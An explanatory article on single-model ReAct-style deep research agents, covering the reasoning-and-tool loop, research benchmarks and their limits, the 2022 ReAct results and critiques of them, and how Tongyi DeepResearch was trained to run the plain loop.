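# ReAct-style single-agent architectures for deep research

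## What a deep research agent is

A deep research agent is a language model that answers a hard question by searching, reading and computing over many steps. It might run a web search, open two of the results, find that they give different dates for the same event, search for a third source, and then write its answer. The answer can be a single name or a long report with citations. OpenAI launched a product called deep research in February 2025, and people now use the name for a class of systems, some commercial and some open for anyone to download.

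In the simplest design for a deep research agent, one model does all the work in a loop. It writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it answers. This design is called ReAct, after a 2022 paper. Other designs split the work among several models, and researchers still disagree about when that is worthwhile.

### Tokens, context and tools

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at one step. Within a single run, the model cannot use anything outside this window unless it learned the same fact in training.

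Research fills the context window quickly. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave several models a search tool over a fixed set of about 100,000 web documents, which averaged 5,179 words each. With a good search tool, OpenAI's GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and got five results from each. At full length, those results would total more than half a million words per question. For budget reasons, the researchers cut every result to its first 512 tokens, which reduced the total to roughly 56,000 tokens. For about one question in seven, the cut removed the answer from every document that contained it.

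In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps go into the context, so later text can build on them. In an agent, a passage of this kind is called a thought, and it changes nothing outside the model's context.

To affect anything beyond its own text, the model needs a tool call, which is text in a format that the surrounding software, called the harness, recognises. When the model writes a search query in this format (an action), the harness runs the search and adds the result to the context (an observation). New facts enter through observations, which the model does not write. The set of tools can be very small. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent two: one takes a query and returns a ranked list of snippets and web addresses, and the other takes an address and a question and returns a summary of the page focused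 on that question. Many agents also have a tool for running Python code.

### One search, or a search that depends on the last one

Retrieval-augmented generation is the older way of connecting a model to a search engine. In its basic form, software searches once with the user's question and pastes the best matches into the model's context, and then the model answers. This works well enough when the question contains the words that lead to the right page.

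Often one search isn't enough to answer a question, because the second query depends on the result of the first. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) gives the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The date is in the article on Thom Yorke, but the question doesn't name him, so a searcher has to find his name before looking up his birthday. When the researchers classified 100 of their questions by hand, 42% had this chained form.

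In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated searching helps. They wrote 824 questions, each of which needs between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles, and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With no search, the model got 41% right. One keyword search that added four articles raised this to 47%. When the researchers supplied all the right articles, the figure was 73%, so most of the shortfall came from failing to find them. They then had the model write five queries in each of five rounds, with everything found so far in its context. At two articles per query, accuracy reached about 52%, a modest gain for 25 searches. The model tended to write near-copies of its earlier queries, and it did not recover after starting in the wrong direction. Telling it not to repeat itself, showing it examples of good query sequences and asking it to think step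 by step helped a lot, and the best run reached 66%. That run also fetched ten articles per query, so the better instructions may not explain the whole improvement.

In that experiment the researchers fixed the number of rounds in advance. An agent decides for itself what to do next and when it has enough:

```
history = [question]
loop:
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action is a final answer: return it
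    observation = harness(action)
    history = history + [thought, action, observation]
```

The model runs in the third line, and the harness handles the rest, including any limit on the number of rounds. Qu and colleagues write the history after t steps as H_t = (q, τ_1, a_1, o_1, …, τ_t, a_t, o_t), where q is the question and τ, a and o are thoughts, actions and observations. The model generates each thought from the history so far, then an action from that history and the new thought. The full record of one run is called its trajectory.

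In this plain version, the history only grows. At step 30 it still contains a wrong guess from step 3, along with every irrelevant page the agent has opened. Methods for shortening or rewriting the history are called context management, and they account for much of the difference between agents.

### One agent or several

In a single-agent system, one model instance controls perception, planning and action in a single sequential loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "solitary reasoning locus" and states that tool use, chain-of-thought reasoning and self-reflection do not make a system multi-agent. An agent that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and searches again is still one agent, because the model writes and criticises the draft from the same history and its criticism goes into the same context.

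A multi-agent system runs two or more model instances with separate contexts and exchanges or combines their outputs. In one common arrangement, a lead agent assigns parts of the task to subagents, which report back. The lead agent receives the reports but usually not the pages they are based on.

Some systems are hard to classify as single-agent or multi-agent. In its longest tests, the LiteResearcher agent had a 64,000-token context window, and when the window filled up, a second model compressed each earlier step into one sentence. Only the first model chooses actions, so the system counts as a single agent with context management. A strict reader could object that the summarising model does some of the perceiving. This objection has some force because a bad summary can mislead the agent just as a bad report from a subagent can.

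### From WebGPT to deep research products

In 2021, OpenAI built a recognisable ancestor of these systems, *WebGPT*, by fine-tuning GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The model could send a query to Bing, click a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, or quote a passage to keep as a reference. After each command, it started with a fresh context that held only a written summary of where things stood. When browsing ended, the model wrote a paragraph-length answer from the question and its saved quotations.

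The team trained WebGPT on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser. They also trained a second model to score answers, using about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over the demonstrators' answers, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum where the questions came from. The team also tried reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards behaviour that earns reward. RL helped somewhat when the model wrote only one answer, but hardly at all when combined with picking the best of many.

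By 2025 RL had become central to training deep research agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained a version of its o3 reasoning model end to end with RL on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, which taught the model to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack when a line of inquiry failed. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes new browsing datasets that the company built for this training. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. Another reasoning model graded the attempts against the answer or the rubric.

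The argument for this approach appears in an interview that Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, gave to the investment firm Sequoia Capital three weeks after the launch. The argument is that optimising a system directly for the desired outcome, when a developer can do so, gives much better results than combining models that nobody trained for the whole task. This is plausible, but OpenAI's launch figures don't show whether it is true. Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. The newer system had a stronger base model, a browser and a Python tool as well as the new training, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separates their effects.

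At launch, a run took 5 to 30 minutes. OpenAI also published a chart in which the pass rate on expert tasks rises with the number of tool calls the model may make. In July 2025 OpenAI offered a version with a visual browser, which works with pages as a person would see them. Since February 2026 users have been able to connect deep research to their own apps and data sources, restrict its searches to sites they trust, and interrupt a run to redirect it. Agents in the same family can now take actions as well as read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe a browser in ChatGPT Work that can complete tasks on some websites where the user has signed in, and scheduled tasks that start when a new email or message arrives.

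### The tests

Six benchmarks recur in research on these agents:

- **HotpotQA** (2018) has about 113,000 questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles.
- **FRAMES** (2024) is the set of 824 questions that Krishna and colleagues used in the experiment above.
- **GAIA**, from Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, has 466 questions of the kind one might give an assistant, at three levels of difficulty, and people got 92% of them right when GPT-4 with plugins got 15%.
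- **Humanity's Last Exam**, from Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, has 2,500 questions that experts in dozens of subjects wrote so that a quick web search would not answer them.
- **BrowseComp** (2025) has 1,266 questions whose answers are very hard to find on the web and easy to check.
- **BrowseComp-Plus** (2025) keeps 830 of the BrowseComp questions and replaces the live web with the fixed set of documents described earlier.

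The last of these exists because a score on the live web depends on more than the agent. Search engines change from month to month, and different teams use different ones. When Chen and colleagues held the documents fixed and changed only the search tool, GPT-5 went from 55.9% with keyword search to 70.1% with a modern tool that matches by meaning. That gain of about 14 points is larger than many papers report for a new agent design. The live web can also contain the answers. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and it blocked several sites before running its own test. However, the builders of the fixed set kept only questions for which they could gather complete evidence, and those may well be the easier ones.

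A good score on one benchmark also doesn't predict a good score on the next. In a table that Qu and colleagues compiled, Claude 4.5 Sonnet beats DeepSeek-V3.2 on the text-only part of GAIA, 71.2% to 63.5%, but scores only 19.6% on BrowseComp, where DeepSeek scores 67.6%. A high score on BrowseComp depends mostly on persistent searching, and an assistant can do well on GAIA with much less of it.

### What short answers leave out

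All six benchmarks ask for a short answer, although people often use deep research products to get a long report. The benchmarks use short answers because a program can check them instantly, for example by comparing "Thom Yorke" with the correct answer. Longer output needs a human or model judge. Mialon and colleagues note that human judges become impractical as the text gets longer and the subject harder. Model judges have biases, such as favouring whichever option comes first, and are of doubtful use for grading a system stronger than themselves. OpenAI ran into the same problem when it tested deep research for safety, and had to adapt several of its evaluations to longer answers.

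A score on a short-answer benchmark such as GAIA reflects one fact at the end of a trajectory. A report may make fifty claims, and the score doesn't measure whether the citations support them, whether the report leaves out something important, or whether it identifies rumours as rumours. An agent could do well on GAIA despite having both of the faults OpenAI warned about when it launched deep research: the agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and it often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

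BrowseComp-Plus tests a little of this, because its agents must cite their sources and state how confident they are. With the better search tool, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for the older GPT-4.1. WebGPT's human judges came closer to grading a report, since they read whole answers for accuracy, coherence and usefulness. But those answers were only a paragraph long, and the model had to quote its sources so that the judges could check the facts without researching each question themselves.

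## ReAct, 2022: the loop and its first tests

WebGPT could search and read, but it had no step for writing out its reasoning between browser commands. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a model that step and tested it on four tasks: answering questions, checking facts, playing a text game set in a house, and shopping on a simulated website. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". The design later became popular, but its first results were mixed. ReAct did much better in the game and the shop than acting without written reasoning. On the multi-step questions, the task closest to deep research, it scored slightly below the same model reasoning without tools.

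### Thoughts as a kind of action

Yao and colleagues begin with an ordinary description of an agent, in which the agent receives an observation o_t at step t and takes an action a_t from a set A. It chooses the action using a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives each action a probability given the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t). In a research task, the question is the first observation, and A contains the possible searches and the possible final answers.

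Some choices are hard to make in a single step. After three searches, the context may already contain everything the agent needs, but working out the right answer from those pages takes several inferences, and this kind of agent has nowhere to write them down.

ReAct enlarges the action set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. When the model picks something from A, the environment returns an observation as before. When it picks something from L, it has written a thought â_t. No observation comes back, and the context just grows by the thought: c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t). (In the household game the software does reply to each thought, but the reply is always "OK.")

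Since L is unlimited, an agent that had to discover useful thoughts by trial and error would face an enormous search. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using PaLM-540B, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model that had already learned from ordinary text what helpful reasoning looks like. In the main experiments they did not train the model. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each a complete trajectory written by a person, and the model continued the pattern on a new task.

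The examples also set how often the model thinks. For questions and fact-checking, the ReAct researchers used dense thoughts, one before every action. The history H_t that Qu and colleagues write for LiteResearcher has this form. For the game and the shop, the ReAct researchers used sparse thoughts, which the model places at a few useful points. A household task can take more than 50 moves, most of them routine, such as opening the next drawer, and a thought before each would add little.

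### One question, step by step

The paper's opening example is a HotpotQA question. It asks what device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote originally worked with. The program is Front Row, which the question doesn't name, and the correct answer is "keyboard function keys". In paraphrase, ReAct's trajectory ran like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
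|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the remote and find its original program | search[Apple Remote] | The program was Front Row |
| 2 | Now find what else controls Front Row | search[Front Row] | No page has that exact name; some similar titles |
| 3 | Try the title that mentions software | search[Front Row (software)] | The remote or the keyboard function keys control it |
| 4 | That gives the answer | finish[keyboard function keys] | (end of run) |

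In its first thought, the model splits the question in two. At steps 2 and 4 it picks the one useful fact out of a paragraph, and at step 3 it recovers from a failed search.

The researchers also ran the question without thoughts. The model made the same three searches and got the same observations, but failed to produce the answer. With reasoning but no searches, it started from the false premise that the remote was originally designed to control Apple TV, and built the rest of its reasoning on that mistake. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the idea, so it is not evidence of how often either failure happens.

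Having the right text in the context doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In *ALR$^2$* (2024), a newer model, Command-R, got the same question wrong when it was given a long context and told to write down the relevant facts before reasoning. It wrote down that the Siri Remote also works with the program, left out the line about the keyboard, and answered "Siri Remote".

### Questions and fact-checking

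Yao and colleagues used two benchmarks for this part, HotpotQA and FEVER. FEVER consists of claims, and the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information. In both cases the model saw only the question or claim, and it had three actions:

- **search[entity]** returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name or, if no such page exists, the names of five similar ones.
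- **lookup[string]** returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser.
- **finish[answer]** ends the run.

This tool was much weaker than the best search systems of 2022. The researchers wanted to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to make the model find information through explicit reasoning.

The prompt contained six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and adding more did not help. In one HotpotQA example, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The person searches for the orogeny, looks up "eastern sector" on its page, and learns that the area is the High Plains. That name is ambiguous, so the person next searches for the High Plains in the United States and finds that the range is 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

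To make the methods comparable, Yao and colleagues built the prompts for the others by deleting parts of these examples. They removed the thoughts to demonstrate acting alone, the actions and observations to demonstrate reasoning alone (chain-of-thought prompting), and all three to demonstrate direct answering. They also included a stronger version of reasoning alone, in which the model wrote 21 separate chains of thought and they took the most common answer.

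The scores below are percentages. HotpotQA counts an answer only if it matches the official one exactly.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, vote over 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then voting if it gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Voting, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |

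ReAct scored about two points higher than acting without thoughts on both HotpotQA and FEVER. Compared with reasoning without actions, it scored 4.6 points higher on FEVER, where a true and a false claim may differ in one small detail and the model needs the exact fact, but two points lower on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, it also scored lower than the model did when answering directly, without reasoning or search.

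The weak search tool is probably part of the reason. An agent that has to guess a page's exact name, and then sees five sentences of it, will often find nothing useful, while PaLM already knew a fair number of the answers. The runs were also short by today's standards. The researchers capped them at seven steps for HotpotQA and five for FEVER, after finding that more steps did not improve ReAct.

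All of these scores were far below those of systems trained for the tasks, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER. The FEVER system was trained on about 90,000 examples, according to the Google blog post *ReAct* (Yao and Cao, 2022), while the prompted model was given three examples.

The best results came from combining the model's internal knowledge with information it looked up. One combination started with ReAct and, if it ran out of steps, switched to voting over chains of thought. The other started with voting and switched to ReAct if no answer won at least half the votes. A split vote is a rough sign that the model can't answer reliably from memory and should search. Both combinations needed only three to five chains of thought to match the results of voting alone with 21.

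One developer later published a rerun with GPT-3.5 Turbo on Ready Tensor, which found similar results for the single methods. ReAct beat reasoning alone on FEVER, 62.0% to 56.8%, but lost on HotpotQA, 29.4% to 36.4%. The advantage of combining methods held only on FEVER, where the better combination beat voting alone by five points. On HotpotQA, neither combination did as well as voting.

### How ReAct fails, and how reasoning alone fails

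ReAct and reasoning alone scored nearly the same on HotpotQA. To find out whether they failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 trajectories by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method.

Invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and 0% of ReAct's. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. In the remaining cases, a little under 30% for each method, the answer was right but its wording didn't match the official one.

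These percentages are shares of each method's failures, and both methods failed on about 70% of the questions. Across all questions, invented facts led to wrong answers on roughly 40% for reasoning alone, and reasoning errors did so on about 34% for ReAct, so ReAct had largely replaced one kind of mistake with another. Some correct answers also rested on something invented: 14% of those from reasoning alone and 6% of those from ReAct. Excluding these answers, the two methods are almost level, with about 25% of questions correct for reasoning alone and 26% for ReAct. With only 50 trajectories in each group, none of these figures is precise, and the 0% is best read as "rare".

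The swap may still be a good one for a research agent, because a reader can check a wrong inference against the real page it came from but has no such page for an invented fact. Access to live Wikipedia also had a benefit that the score did not reflect. One HotpotQA question asks about the size of a hotel that had expanded since the benchmark's builders recorded the answer. Only ReAct found the current figure, which did not match the outdated label.

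In many of the reasoning errors, the model kept repeating the same thought and action and getting the same observation. Yao and colleagues suspected greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the single most likely next token. Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, found the same problem in small open models playing the household game. A model would try to take an object from a place that didn't contain it, and repeat the attempt until it reached the 50-step limit.

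Dutta and Hsiao then had one model write a diagnosis of each failed run before starting over. This turned some failed games into successes. In another game, the model wrote that it had been stuck in a loop looking for lettuce in the fridge and would do something different if it happened again. It still went back to the fridge on every later attempt, because the diagnosis described the loop but didn't correct the false assumption that the fridge had lettuce in it. Later agents such as MiroThinker do much more to check their own runs.

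### The game and the shop

ALFWorld is a text game in which the player completes tasks such as heating an egg or putting a clean cloth on a counter. The player types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" and can see what a place contains only after going there. For each of the six task types, Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games with sparse thoughts and made six prompts from them, one for each ordered pair of games. To test acting alone, they removed the thoughts from the same solved games.

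With their best prompts, ReAct succeeded in 71% of 134 new games and acting alone succeeded in 45%. ReAct's success rate depended heavily on the prompt and averaged 57% across the six, but even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best one for acting alone. BUTLER, a system trained to imitate about 100,000 expert games for each type of task, succeeded in 37%.

Without thoughts, the model often failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done. That may be why thoughts helped much more here than on HotpotQA, where runs lasted a few steps and there was little to keep track of.

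The researchers also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. They rewrote the examples so that the thoughts covered only the goal and the current subgoal, in the style of an earlier robotics system called Inner Monologue. This removed thoughts about when a subgoal was finished, what came next, and where in a house an object was likely to be. The best prompt then scored 53%, and most of the advantage over acting alone disappeared.

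In WebShop, the agent is told to buy, for example, a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price under $140, and must find one among 1.18 million products. With one worked example, ReAct bought something that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tests, against 30.1% for acting without reasoning. Two systems trained on the task succeeded in about 29%, and expert humans in 59.6%. The humans looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often.

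People could also intervene by editing the agent's thoughts. In one ALFWorld game that ReAct had failed, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added a hint to another, and the agent went on to finish the task. The person typed a few words instead of taking over for dozens of moves. This single anecdote is a small piece of evidence that the agent's actions depended on what its thoughts contained.

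### Training on the loop's own successes

ReAct prompting worked only with a very large model. When Yao and colleagues tried the four formats on versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, ReAct performed worst on HotpotQA. Six examples were apparently too few for a smaller model to learn both to reason and to use the tool.

So they ran the 540-billion-parameter model with ReAct prompts, kept 3,000 trajectories that ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned the smaller models to reproduce them in full, with thoughts, actions and observations. They did the same for the other three formats. On the smaller models, ReAct had been the worst of the four formats with prompting, but it was the best after fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on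 the 540-billion one.

Fine-tuning on direct answers or on reasoning alone worked much less well, and those models started to get worse after relatively few training steps. The researchers' explanation is that such training teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them made up, while training on ReAct trajectories teaches it to look facts up, a skill that carries over to new questions. This experiment has mattered more for later research agents than the prompting results have. The researchers suggested that reinforcement learning could take the idea further, and Tongyi DeepResearch is one of the systems that later used it to train a model for this loop.

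### The objection: do the thoughts do anything?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that ReAct succeeds in ALFWorld because the model copies worked examples that closely resemble the task, not because of the thoughts or their position among the actions. Yao and colleagues had always given the model two examples of the same type as the game it was about to play.

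Verma and colleagues tested this by changing the examples and leaving everything else alone. In one version they gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single plan at the beginning. In another they replaced the thoughts with the sort of stock encouragement that people add to prompts, such as an instruction to work step by step, which carries no information about the task. In others, one or both of the examples came from a different type of task. These are the success rates, in per cent:

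| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Encouragement only | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The collapse in the bottom row is the most striking result because the household and its commands stay largely the same across task types. A follow-up test gave GPT-3.5 Instruct two kinds of task that it should have managed if it had understood its examples. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do it with two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When the examples showed how to heat an object, which includes picking it up and putting it in a microwave, and the task was only to put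 an object somewhere, the rate fell from 18% to 0%.

The thoughts were also poor guides to the next action. Immediately after writing a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct chose an invalid game action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 80% of the time.

A peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds WebShop and more models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, and reaches the same conclusions.

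The evidence that performance depends on similar examples is strong, and this dependence explains why the absolute scores of 2022 were so high for a model with two examples. It can't explain the gap between ReAct and acting alone, because Yao and colleagues used the same solved games for both. Adding thoughts to those examples still raised the score from 45% to 71%. Verma and colleagues did not test acting alone on their newer models, so their table doesn't show whether that gap had closed.

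Their evidence on the content of thoughts is weaker. For the three GPT models, encouragement worked about as well as real thoughts, or better. For Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, replacing real thoughts with encouragement cut the success rate nearly in half, from 34 games out of 60 to 18. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, even with so few games. The 2022 test with restricted thoughts also suggested that content matters. Perhaps a model has to be good enough to use its thoughts before their content matters, but four models are too few to be sure.

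Putting all the thoughts at the start helped the GPT models a great deal, which contradicts the idea that thoughts must alternate with actions. But ALFWorld is unusually well suited to plans made in advance. Bhambri and colleagues note that they can move the thoughts to the start only because the environment doesn't change in the meantime. A player who has to cool a pan and put it on a counter knows every stage before making a move, and lacks only the pan's location. For the Apple Remote question, a plan written at the start could not have mentioned Front Row unless the model already knew about it. Verma and colleagues did not run tests on HotpotQA or FEVER, and they say their results cover sequential decision-making in ALFWorld and that other kinds of problem need their own tests.

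### Models trained to think between tool calls

Since 2022, worked examples have mostly disappeared from prompts. Developers now train models to write thoughts between tool calls, a pattern they often call interleaved thinking, so the prompt no longer has to demonstrate it. The newsletter article *Open-Weights Coding Leader* contrasts M2, one such model from the Chinese company MiniMax, with DeepSeek-R1, which writes one block of reasoning and then its final output.

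MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes the choice to the unpredictability of tools. A search may return an error, or a page that contradicts the last one, and a model that did all its reasoning beforehand cannot take this into account. The same unpredictability separates research from ALFWorld.

The design raises a practical question that Yao and colleagues did not face with their short runs. Once the model has acted on a thought, does the thought still need to be in the context? Removing old thoughts saves tokens, and many people who ran M2 did remove them, often by accident, because their software had been written for models that don't need them. MiniMax (2025) compared the two ways of running M2 on four benchmarks:

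| Benchmark | Earlier thoughts kept | Earlier thoughts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

On BrowseComp, the benchmark closest to deep research, keeping the thoughts raised the score by 12.6 points, a 40% relative gain, which suggests that the agent relies on them. The gap was small on software bugs, perhaps because a programming agent leaves much of its progress in the files it edits and can reread them. A search agent has no such files. The pages it reads stay in its context, but its reasons for giving up on a lead or suspecting a particular answer may exist only in its thoughts.

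Another possible explanation for some of the loss is that a history without earlier thoughts is unfamiliar to M2, which MiniMax built to work with those thoughts in view. Replacing the old thoughts with filler text of the same length, like the encouragement in Verma and colleagues' experiment, would help separate the two explanations, but MiniMax's comparison doesn't include such a run. It also doesn't show whether M2 needs every thought in full or could do as well with a short summary.

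Even so, the claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters does not apply as well to trained models on a long search as it does to prompted models in a household game. The part of the objection about similarity is stronger. For prompted models, Verma and colleagues' point largely holds that an agent that does well with two examples of one task may fail at a closely related one. Training removes the examples from the prompt, but the same worry then applies to the training tasks. A model that has practised on thousands of search problems may be good at research in general, or only at problems and tools like the ones it practised on. MiniMax treats this as a current problem, and argues that an agent generalises only if it can cope with disturbances from its environment.

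The objection also weakens one of the advantages Yao and colleagues claimed for ReAct, that people could inspect the thoughts to understand why the model acted as it did. A model that writes a sensible plan and then makes a move the game doesn't allow is clearly not following the plan. An agent's user should likewise be careful about taking a tidy explanation beside a search query as the reason for the search.

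## Tongyi DeepResearch: a model trained to run the plain loop

In 2022, PaLM needed six worked examples in its prompt to run the ReAct loop on a HotpotQA question. In 2025, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released a model that runs the same loop without examples because it was trained to do so. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the design, and anyone can download the model. It is much smaller than PaLM, with 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token.

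### The loop and its tools

A complete run of the agent is the trajectory

H_T = (τ_0, a_0, o_0, …, τ_T, a_T),

where τ, a and o are thoughts, actions and observations. The last action, a_T, is the answer, so no observation follows it. At each step, the model draws its next thought and action from

τ_t, a_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}).

The policy π depends on the whole history, which starts with the instructions and the question. The design has no separate planning stage and no second model that chooses the tools. Any plan the agent makes is part of one of its thoughts, and it influences later steps only because it stays in the history.

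The model has five tools:

- **Search** takes a list of queries, runs them on Google at the same time, and returns the top ten results for each, with a title, a snippet and an address.
- **Visit** takes web addresses and a goal, such as finding a date. It fetches each page, and a second model extracts the parts that bear on the goal.
- **Python Interpreter** runs code in an isolated environment and returns whatever the code prints.
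- **Google Scholar** searches academic publications.
- **File Parser** answers questions about files such as PDFs, spreadsheets and videos. It converts them to text, transcribing any speech, and a second model reads the result.

The model receives short instructions to investigate thoroughly, use credible and diverse sources, and put markers around its final answer. The instructions also include the date and a brief description of each tool. The rest of the model's knowledge about research comes from training.

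### A run, turn by turn

One turn of a loop like this goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the instructions, the question and the history.
2. The model writes a thought and then a tool call, with the tool's name and its inputs.
3. The harness stops the model at the end of the call. Otherwise the model might continue and write an imaginary search result, since a result comes next in the trajectories it has learned from.
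4. The harness runs the tool. Tongyi's version limits the rate of requests, reuses stored results, retries after a timeout, and switches to a backup search service if the main one fails.
5. The harness adds the result to the history, checks the limits, and starts the next turn. In Tongyi's tests, the limits were 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of context.

The example below shows how the turns fit together. Its question, names, pages and results are all invented. The question is: "A storm destroyed a lighthouse on a North Sea island, and the engineer who rebuilt it in the 1870s later designed a bridge that no longer stands. For how many days was the bridge open?"

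| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question doesn't name the engineer or the bridge, so start with the lighthouse | Search, two queries | One of twenty results mentions the Skarholm lighthouse, rebuilt in 1876 |
| 1 | Find out who rebuilt it | Visit the Skarholm page | The engineer was Tobias Renn |
| 2 | Look for bridges by Renn | Search, two queries | He designed one at Corrie, still in use, and one at Aldmouth, now demolished |
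| 3 | It must be Aldmouth; get both dates | Visit two pages about the bridge | One page has it open from 1890 to 3 November 1938; the other has it opening on 14 May 1891 |
| 4 | The pages disagree about the opening, so find a better source | Google Scholar | Builders finished the bridge in late 1890, and traffic first crossed on 14 May 1891 |
| 5 | That explains the disagreement; count the days | Python Interpreter | 17339 |
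| 6 | Both dates now have support | Answer: 17,339 days | (end of run) |

The harness doesn't compare sources. The model can notice the conflict at step 3 because both opening dates are in its context, but it could also ignore it and count from 1890. Training has to make the model more likely to run the extra search.

The run also depends on the goals that the model writes for Visit. If the goal at step 3 had mentioned only the opening, the second model might have left out the closing date, and the agent would have had to visit the page again to find it.

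### Why the team kept the loop plain

By 2025 developers could choose from many designs more elaborate than ReAct, with fixed stages, specialised prompts or several agents. The Tongyi team chose ReAct for its simplicity, citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods that can use increasing computation eventually beat methods that rely on hand-built knowledge. Applied to agents, this implies that a rigid framework makes up for the weaknesses of current models but hinders better ones.

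Tongyi's results fit this argument but don't test it. Its model scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, against 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet, both much larger models. All three ran ReAct, so the comparison is good evidence that training matters. To show that a plain loop is better than a structured one, the team would have had to run the same trained model in both, with the same amount of computation. Its more elaborate Heavy Mode, which combines several parallel agents that rewrite their context as they go, scored 58.3%, but it also used more computation.

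The training also relies on a good deal of hand-built structure, including the methods for generating questions, the filters for trajectories and the rules for choosing what the model practises next. This structure may still be better placed in training than in the agent loop, because the team builds it only once and the finished model can search in an order that nobody planned.

Training can't remove the plain loop's need to fit the whole history in the context window. The team lists the model's 128,000-token window as a limitation for the most complex tasks. It also trained the model to work in a second mode that replaces the history with a running report.

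### Mid-training and worked examples

The team started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a general language model trained to predict ordinary text, which contains few research trajectories. If such a model goes straight to the usual final training, it has to learn to act as an agent and to respond to users at the same time, and the team argues that these aims can conflict.

So the team added an intermediate stage, called mid-training, in which the model still predicts the next token but much of the text is synthetic agent data written by other models. This data includes first steps towards answering a question, chains of reasoning from a set of facts, and points in a trajectory where the agent must choose between several next steps. The first part of mid-training used a context of 32,000 tokens. The second used 128,000 and added many agent sequences of 64,000 tokens or more. The team mixed in some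 ordinary text so the model would keep its general abilities.

Models generated much of this data by writing down what they would do, without any real response from a tool. Such data is cheap to produce and almost unlimited, but the model can't learn from it whether a given search would have worked.

The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on complete trajectories with real tool results. Strong open models produced these trajectories by attempting hard questions, and the team kept only the good attempts. In each training sample, the input was the history up to some step and the output was the next thought and tool call. The team started with samples of up to 40,000 tokens, then moved to samples of up to 128,000. More than 20% of the samples were longer than 32,000 tokens and had over ten tool calls.

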